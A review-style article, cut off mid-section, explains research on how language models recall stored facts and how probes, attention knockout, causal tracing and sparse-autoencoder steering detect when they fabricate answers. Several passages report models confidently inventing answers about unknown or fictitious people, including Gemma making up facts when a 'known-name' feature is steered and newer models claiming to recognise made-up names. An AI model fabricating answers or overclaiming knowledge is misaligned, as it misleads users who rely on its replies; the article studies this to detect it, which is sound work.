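# Knowledge retrieval and fabrication detection as two routes to truthful answers in language models

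## What it means to read truthfulness from inside a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which small piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats until it has an answer. The result depends on the model's parameters, billions of numbers set by training on a huge body of text. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to look just like the right ones. People call these wrong answers hallucinations, though the word has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 frameworks for hallucination and uses the word for any error. Since about 2022, a line of research has tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by looking at the numbers the model computes while answering, rather than at the answer's wording.

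Take a question about a famous subject: "What is the capital of South Carolina?" A model that answers "Columbia" by drawing on an association stored in its parameters has recalled the fact. "I don't know" would be an abstention, if an odd one here. A fabrication would be some plausible city without any stored tie to the state, say "Helena". ("Charleston" would be a different kind of mistake, since the model's link between Charleston and South Carolina is probably strong.)

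A more obscure question is "Who was the director of The White Suit?" The film is Serbian, and Lazar Ristovski directed it. A model that recalled this would give his name, and one that abstained would again say "I don't know". Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) put the question to GPT-3 in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and it answered that Sachin Kundalkar directed the film. That looks like a fabrication, although nobody can be sure from the text alone, which is as fluent and flat as the sentence about Columbia.

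Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that a model's internal activity carries signals of whether its answer is right, and that these truthfulness signals have two sources. The question-anchored signal comes from information that flows from the question into the answer, and it dominates for well-known subjects. The answer-anchored signal comes from evidence in the generated answer itself and dominates for obscure subjects.

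The experiments locate the sources of a signal that can be read once the model has an answer. They don't show that models have two ways of getting answers right. An answer-anchored signal might let an observer mark "Sachin Kundalkar" as probably wrong, but it would not supply the correct answer, "Lazar Ristovski". A model can also produce a correct answer without carrying a signal about its correctness, or carry the signal without acting on it, for instance by abstaining.

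### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

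Every layer makes two additions to a token's vector:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, multiplies each position's vector by its weight and by a learned matrix, and adds up the results. Each layer has many heads. Later positions get a weight of zero, so the hidden states of the question cannot contain anything about the answer that follows. The hidden states of the answer can contain anything that attention has carried over from the question.

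A language model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process, and it cannot take a token back. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) illustrates the errors this can cause with a sentence about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. Once a model has written that the town is in "the republic of", it can no longer finish with "Morocco", because Morocco is a kingdom, so it writes "Niger". If it has begun a sentence about the town's population and the figure was never in its training data, it can only guess.

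### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, in this case whether an answer is correct. They put questions to a model, grade each answer against a reference, and save the hidden state at one chosen token and layer. Some of the cases serve to fit the probe and the rest to test it; Luo and colleagues use 2,000 questions of each kind per dataset. The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies every number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

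p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training a probe doesn't change the model's parameters, so a probe that works shows that information about correctness is present in a simple form, but not whether the model uses it. Probing also requires access to the hidden states, so this research relies on models whose parameters anyone can download (the twelve in the study by Luo and colleagues range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters). Both that study and the one by Orgad and colleagues exclude cases where the model refuses to answer, so their detection scores are not evidence about abstention.

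The standard score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Some papers call the score AUC or multiply it by 100.

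Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not require a cut-off. The probe in the example classifies three of the five answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and four with a cut-off of 0.65, although its ranking of the answers stays the same. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC but poor accuracy if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

Reading truthfulness from hidden states also requires choosing which token to read. A thirty-token answer from a 32-layer model has nearly a thousand hidden states, and most belong to words that hardly affect whether the answer is correct. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of South Carolina begins its reply with "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". Only "Columbia" is an exact answer token, which Orgad and colleagues define as a token whose modification would alter the answer's correctness, regardless of what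 follows. Changing "hub" to "centre" would leave the answer correct. The exact question tokens are "South Carolina", the subject, and "capital", the property the question asks for. Luo and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to identify these question and answer tokens, and a manual check found it correct for 99.9% of subjects, 95.8% of properties and 96.6% of answers.

### How researchers came to look inside

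The early motive was a worry about training. A model that learns to imitate human text will imitate human mistakes as well, so it may output something false even where its hidden states separate true from false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for that separation without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Exactly one of the pair is true, so the two probabilities should add up to one, and they should not both sit at one half. Their method looks for a probe that keeps the following sum small across all questions:

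[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Over ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method does not determine which of its two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment was more accurate. Their most telling result comes from UnifiedQA. When they added wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of that model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models did not show such a drop in the accuracy of their answers.

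Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states. Their 6,084 labeled sentences covered six topics. They made most of them by filling a template with the correct value or, for false sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", a value from another row of the same table. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the topic. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few examples to label the sentences gave about 54%. Llama 2's results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, and Azaria and Mitchell conjectured that its training text contained more information about cities.

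But the models had read these sentences, whereas they generate hallucinations themselves. On 245 statements that OPT generated, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Part of the problem was the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to about 0.88 for the best layer, which had an AUROC of 0.76, increased accuracy from 64% to a still modest 71%.

*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that hidden states also carry a signal before the model begins its answer. A classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token of the query predicted whether the response would be a hallucination with 84% accuracy on average across 15 kinds of task. It did not transfer well between kinds of task. A version trained on translation was right on only 37.5% of question-answering cases, which is worse than random guessing.

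Orgad and colleagues then compared token positions systematically, without restricting the length of the models' answers. They found that the signal was strong just after the question, weaker early in the answer, and strongest at the exact answer tokens. The AUROC values below are for probes on trivia questions (the TriviaQA dataset) and mathematics problems.

| Token the probe uses | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
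|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token scores highest in every column, but for Llama on trivia its margin over the last token is only 0.02. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Even when one worked on a new task, it seldom beat a simple measure of the model's confidence in its output tokens. Orgad and colleagues took this as evidence against a universal encoding of truth.

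They also had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. For some kinds of error, including questions on which a model mostly gave the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. The models therefore held information about which answers were correct that their ordinary output did not reflect, and using it required an outside classifier trained on graded answers.

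None of these studies settled where the signal comes from. The hidden state at "Columbia" reflects both the word itself and whatever information attention has brought in from "capital" and "South Carolina". A probe on that hidden state might be detecting a match between question and answer, or something about the answer that it could detect without the question. It may not even be detecting truth, since *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model recalled stored knowledge.

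### Attention knockout

Separating the ingredients requires removing one of them. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout for this kind of purpose in a study of how models retrieve facts. The method works because attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The model computes raw attention scores, then converts them into weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. If a token attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and no information passes directly from the blocked position to that token at that layer.

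Knockout blocks only direct attention between tokens. A block at one layer, or between one pair of tokens, may therefore fail to stop information that reaches an intermediate token in an early layer and travels on from there. Geva and colleagues block several neighbouring layers at a time. Luo and colleagues, who use knockout to tell the two signals apart, stop every later token from attending to the exact question tokens, at all layers up to the one the probe uses. They keep the answer's wording fixed, so if the model wrote "Columbia" because the question mentioned South Carolina, the word and any evidence it carries remain after the block.

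### Popular and long-tail subjects

The claim about two sources depends on how well known a subject is, so researchers need a way to measure this. A small number of people, places and works account for a large share of the mentions in texts, while a very long tail of others is hardly written about. Researchers call these popular and long-tail entities. Ideally, they would count how often the training text mentions each one, but this is laborious because someone has to work out which "Pierre" each mention refers to, and for many models the training text is not public. Mallen and colleagues instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article.

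Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,282 questions in English. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (*The White Suit*, director, Lazar Ristovski). They turned these triples into questions with a handwritten template for each of 16 relations ("Who was the director of …?"). Random sampling would have filled the set with obscure subjects, so they favoured triples whose subject occurred more often in a sample of web text. An answer counts as correct if any part of it matches an accepted one. PopQA became a common test because models do much better on its popular subjects than on its obscure ones.

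*RPDR* (2026), a method for improving answers about rare subjects, still defines the long tail by page views, as everything below a monthly threshold. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) adds incoming links, edits, article length and the number of Wikidata triples as alternative measures, and notes that the article on a rare entity is often only a sentence or two long. All these measures describe the subject, not the individual fact, and a famous subject can have obscure facts. According to *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024), 65% of PopQA's questions concern facts that never appear among the triples extracted from Wikipedia abstracts.

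A correct answer on PopQA does not always show recall, because a model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, or answer "red" to a question about colour. Some wrong answers are due more to an ambiguous question than to a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, GPT-3 answered "France" when asked "In what country is Pierre?", but the question was about the capital of South Dakota.

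## How a model recalls a stored fact

To complete the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model needs a stored association, because the name "Barack Obama" doesn't indicate Honolulu. It also has to combine the subject, "Barack Obama", with the relation expressed by the remaining words. The model makes its prediction at the last position, "of", so attention must carry the information it needs from the subject to that position. Luo and colleagues block this flow of information, among others, when they cut off the question.

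Geva and colleagues traced how information moves through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They took about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. On their account, early layers first add information to the subject's hidden state. Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the answer from the subject's hidden state.

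### From the subject to the answer

Enrichment happens mostly at "Obama", the last token of the name. The model starts with one vector for "Barack" and one for "Obama". Attention carries information from "Barack" to the "Obama" position, and the early MLPs add information associated with the full name. The resulting hidden state encodes many attributes, perhaps Honolulu, Chicago and the presidency. Since no token can attend to later ones, the model builds this state without using the later words that ask for a birthplace.

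Geva and colleagues examined what such a state contains by converting it into a ranking of words, using the operation that a model normally applies to its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The researchers then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 for the average of the name's starting vectors, so most of the information must come from the layers. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

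The words "was born in the city of" shape the hidden state at "of", which comes to specify what kind of attribute to look for. In attention knockout experiments, blocking the last position from attending to the non-subject tokens, over a window of neighbouring layers, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers, so Geva and colleagues infer that the relation information arrives first. Part of the subject effect arises because these models rely heavily on attending to the first token of any text, which in the Obama prompt belongs to the subject. With the first token left unblocked, the largest subject effect was about 40%.

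In the extraction step, attention uses the hidden state at "of" and the enriched state at "Obama" to add "Honolulu" to the state at "of". Geva and colleagues found that the top-ranked word in at least one attention layer's addition matched the model's eventual answer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens cut GPT-2's figure to 30.2%, and blocking the non-subject tokens cut it to 31.5%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention was not just copying the most prominent attribute. In roughly 30% of GPT-2's extractions, an attention head's parameters linked part of the name to the answer, for instance "iPod" to "Apple", which means the MLPs don't hold all of the stored associations. Nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers showed no extraction by attention, so the three steps describe the usual case but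 not every case.

### Causal tracing

Knockout shows what a model loses when information cannot pass. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a year earlier, asks which part of the computation can bring a lost answer back. It takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Obama prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "Barack Obama", which makes "Honolulu" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved hidden state, and let the model continue from there. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

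indirect effect = p(answer, noise with one state restored) − p(answer, noise only)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention contributions at that token separately, the peak effects were 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which fits the later account of extraction.

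They then tried to write a fact into one middle-layer MLP. They treated its second matrix, *W*, as a lookup table that receives a vector *k* standing for the subject and returns a vector of facts about it. The edit adds one simple term to the matrix:

*W*new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the gap between the desired vector for this subject and the one the matrix currently returns. *C* summarises the vectors the layer receives on ordinary text, and dividing by it limits the damage to other facts. On a test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

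Successfully editing a fact at a layer doesn't prove that the original fact was stored there. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) points to earlier work in which the best layers to edit often differed from the layers that tracing picked out. The paper suggests that an edit can succeed at any stage that the subject's hidden state has to pass through, wherever the model stores the knowledge.

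### Partial contributions that add up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a messier process than the three steps, which suggest that attention selects one attribute and leaves the others behind. The paper studied Pythia 2.8B on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, before it computes probabilities. The final hidden state is a sum of what the attention heads and MLPs add, so researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to the score of "Honolulu".

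Some heads attend mainly to the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, whether or not they answer the prompt. One such head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Relation heads attend mainly to the relation. Given "is in the country of", they raise the scores of many countries, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position also raise many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. The top three candidates for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" reflect both the subject and the relation. France came first, followed by Belgium, which is the wrong country, and Paris, which is closely associated with the tower but is not a country.

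Chughtai and colleagues excluded several components that lowered the correct answer's score. Among the remaining components, subject heads supplied 18% of the score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. More than half of the score therefore came from relation heads and MLPs, which also raise the scores of wrong answers. On the country prompts, removing the subject heads' direct contribution still raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 250%, and removing the relation heads' raised it by 710%.

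Subject heads and relation heads are less distinct than their names suggest. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, a boundary they admit is somewhat arbitrary. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation, because information about the player had already moved into the relation tokens. When they blocked this transfer, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player.

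### Why an answer always comes out

A language model always gives some token the highest score, even if no stored fact supports it. The invented scores below illustrate this for the Obama prompt, with only four candidates. In the last column, an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's and adds nothing to the scores.

| Next word | Score from subject | Score from relation | Total | Probability | Probability with an unfamiliar name |
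|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 4 | 2 | 6 | 71% | 9% |
| Chicago | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10% | 24% |
| Paris | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 66% |
| president | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10% | 1% |

For Obama, neither source is enough alone, because the subject favours "president" as much as "Honolulu" and the relation favours "Paris". Only their sum ranks "Honolulu" first. For the unfamiliar name, the relation still contributes, and the model confidently fabricates the answer "Paris". The words "in the city of" restrict the answer to a city, and the model's general preference among cities determines which one it gives.

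The explanation goes beyond the experiments, because Chughtai and colleagues tested only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten candidates, and they did not test unfamiliar names. In practice, a name usually contributes something to the answer. Geva and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that link the fragment "oglu" to "Turkish" and "Sven" to "Swedish", so even an invented person's name can pull the answer towards a plausible place. The sum in the table also leaves out the features in models that mark a name as known or unknown. Finally, a strong but wrong association can determine the answer, as "Chicago" might for Obama.

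### Newer and multilingual models

Most of this picture came from models that were already small and old when researchers studied them. Hochman and colleagues re-examined the enrichment step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each. They froze the subject's hidden state at one layer, passed it to every higher layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still produced the answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The subject's hidden state is therefore enriched enough for recall at an early layer, although for some facts this took until layer 15 or even 20.

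Next, they looked for layers that the subject could skip. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed some layers the activations for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". The shortest working routes their search found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector as a step. A third of the routes in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second route, usually longer and deeper. It is unclear whether a model ever uses these second routes without such interference.

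This makes it hard to say that a fact sits in a particular layer. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with a single MLP at the token "Jordan", but presents this as a case idealised for legibility. In the extraction step, later positions also evidently read the subject at several stages, not only once it is complete. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the finished state of the subject and replaced all the earlier ones, Llama lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%.

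The relative contributions of MLPs and attention also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs mattered most at the subject's last token, as in older work. In models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that it contributes more than the MLPs.

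That conclusion depends on the method. Restoring early attention in a noisy run of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 recovered much of the answer's probability. But when Choe and colleagues held the most influential attention layer in its noisy state, the recovery shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. They argue that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. A third test, which removed the output of five layers at a time, again pointed to attention. The difference between model families is also inconsistent. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Qwen in the third test, and one 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. It is safer to conclude that early layers enrich the subject in all these families, with a mix of MLPs and attention that varies by model.

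Multilingual models settle the language of the answer late in recall. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied three such models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They copied the hidden state at the last position of an English prompt into the same position of a prompt in another language. For example, if the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the Spanish one asks for the capital of Germany, a copy from the right layer makes the model name Germany's capital in English. The copied state therefore carried the relation and the output language, while the subject still came from the Spanish prompt.

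In XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text the same way as GPT, information about the relation reached the last position before information about the language did. Fierro and colleagues infer that subject enrichment is largely independent of language but that extraction is not. Two of their findings differed from earlier ones in English. MLPs did much of the extracting in XGLM and EuroLLM for most languages, and XGLM showed no sign of the early MLP site that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2. The results provide little evidence about languages in which a model rarely succeeds. EuroLLM, for example, completed 2,332 facts correctly in English but only 42 in Japanese, too few to analyse.

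### Limits of the methods and prompts

Every intervention puts the model into a state that it would not reach by itself. Other components may also compensate for a blocked one, so a small effect doesn't show that the blocked component was unused. Results can also depend on the measure. In EuroLLM, Fierro and colleagues got a different ranking of important components from probabilities than from raw scores. Reading a hidden state as a list of words is an approximation, and Geva and colleagues warn that it is weakest in the early layers, where enrichment begins.

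The prompts are a more serious restriction. These studies analyse short sentences that stop just before the answer, and they look at the first token that follows. A model writing a biography of Obama might reach his birthplace after three paragraphs. The experiments don't show how much it would then rely on his name to produce "Honolulu", and how much on the text it had already written. The studies also use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so they describe successful recall but don't measure how often recall fails.

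They also do not cover facts that a prompt expresses indirectly. "The 44th president of the United States was born in the city of" has the same answer, but the model must first work out that the description refers to Obama, and by then it may have passed the early layers that do most of the enriching. Chughtai and colleagues leave a similar prompt, about the city with the world's largest church, to future work. Pictures raise a related problem because they show the subject without naming it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that factual recall degrades severely in three models of the LLaVA family, which attach image input to an existing language model, but very little in Gemma 3 12B.

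## How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model's early layers add associated information to a familiar name but add little to an invented one. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) paired the names of real people with invented names of the same token length, such as "Halvard Kessler", and converted late hidden states of a small model, Phi-2, into words. Tesla yielded "alternating current" and Curie "radioactivity", while the invented names yielded only fragments of names.

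The difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar name may not be visible in a model's output. When Phi-2 was given a sentence about a mountain's height to complete, it predicted a specific figure both for Mount Cook, which exists, and for Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one.

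Phi-2 may just have lacked information about Silverhorn. But some models also appear to mark a name as unfamiliar, and researchers found these marks with a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to a recognisable property. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, has a fixed direction *d*, which is a vector of the same length as the hidden state:

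hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The activation *a* is the amount of each feature in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant vector. Nearly all activations are zero. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features that describes each hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B with 50 of them.

To build one, researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and adjust the autoencoder to keep this sum small:

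loss = (distance between hidden state and reconstruction)² + λ × (number of active features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a rougher reconstruction. Training does not specify what each feature should stand for, so researchers infer this afterwards from the texts on which the feature is active, and they can get it wrong. The reconstruction also loses information. In Kazei's study it captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

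Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. Researchers add the feature's direction to a hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength α, and let the model continue:

new hidden state = hidden state + α*d*

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that depend on whether a model knows the subject of a question. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, complete sentences about them, for instance with a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect, since a model can guess the genre of a song it has never encountered,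 or know a film but miss the attributes tested.

For each feature, they then compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The separation score for unknown names is

s(unknown) = share of unknown names with the feature active − share of known names with the feature active

The score for known names reverses the subtraction. A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known names has a score of 0.6 for unknown names.

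Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for every type of subject, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and picked the highest. A feature scoring 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities would rank below one scoring 0.5 on everything. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the top-ranked unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature responded to the genuine versions.

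In this model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that earlier layers hold more specialised and less reliable features. This fits the order of the recall steps, because a model has to combine the tokens of a title before it can distinguish "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men".

A further check used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-name feature was active more often, as expected, but it still missed nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have occurred in the training text anyway.

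### Unfamiliar names or odd-looking ones

Rare names contain unlikely sequences of tokens, so a feature that responds to them could be detecting surprising text rather than a lack of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text. The correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model gave the token was below 0.07 for all the features they tested. Tokens that activated the unknown-name feature tended to be less probable, but the effect was modest.

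A stronger control uses obscure names that are real. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the study used 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones that follow Polish word forms. It did not look for particular features. It measured how concentrated the activity inside an MLP was when the model reached the end of the question. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of one unit (neuron) in the MLP, the calculation is

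pᵢ = aᵢ² / (sum of all a²)

concentration = sum of all pᵢ²

The result is 1 when a single neuron is active and 0.25 when four neurons are equally active. At the best layer, the better of this measure and a related entropy measure separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and domain. It separated famous from obscure real names just as well (0.96 to 1.00), so the signal can't be due only to invented names looking strange.

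But the same kind of measure also separated obscure athletes from invented ones (AUROC 0.70 to 0.82), although the models could hardly describe either group. Brzezinka treats this separation as an upper limit on how much the look of the names contributes, because the models may also have some slight familiarity with the real names. Studies that compare only real and invented names therefore probably overstate how well a model registers what it knows.

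### Steering refusals

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a feature that marks unknown names changes the model's answers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown subjects and added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information.

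Ferrando and colleagues found that raising the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, for all four types of subject. In a separate test, they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction contributes to refusals in this model. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

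The evidence that the known-name feature causes fabrication is weaker. Raising the feature reduced refusals only slightly. In the published example, Gemma at first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers raised the feature.

The steering was also strong, with an α of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the hidden state vector. Without steering, Gemma said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born in Berlin. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths many replies began with stray characters.

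Kazei tried gentler pushes on the same model, with a direction taken from a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the length of the hidden state turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, respectively. Pushes of the same strength in random directions converted 3% to 20%. Kazei reached 87% only with a push several times longer than the hidden state. This suggests that near-total refusal depends on a forceful intervention, though the experiment is not a replication of Ferrando and colleagues' work, because it used a different direction and different questions.

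The effects were weaker in the larger models. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused more often when the researchers raised the unknown-name feature, but raising the known-name feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given subject. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature weakened this tendency for known names, and raising the known-name feature slightly strengthened it for unknown ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names.

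### Less attention to the name

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found attention heads that extract attributes from a name, such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature at the last token of a name reduced this attention, even for known names, and raising the known-name feature increased it.

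To check that this was not just an effect of disturbing the model, they compared each feature with ten random ones at the same strength. The table shows how many of the ten each chosen feature outdid by a statistically significant margin.

| Model | Known-name feature increases attention | Unknown-name feature reduces attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
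| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B beat 9 of 10 random features, although the result for the best one looks like a failure. A model may therefore spread the signal over several features, so steering only one of them would underestimate the effect of the whole mechanism.

If the mechanism works this way without intervention, marking a name as unknown makes a refusal more likely and reduces the flow of information from the name to the answer. The reduced flow does no harm when the name is invented, because there is nothing to extract, but it could interfere with recall when the name is obscure and the model does know something about it.

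### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how features influence one another in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a sports figure.

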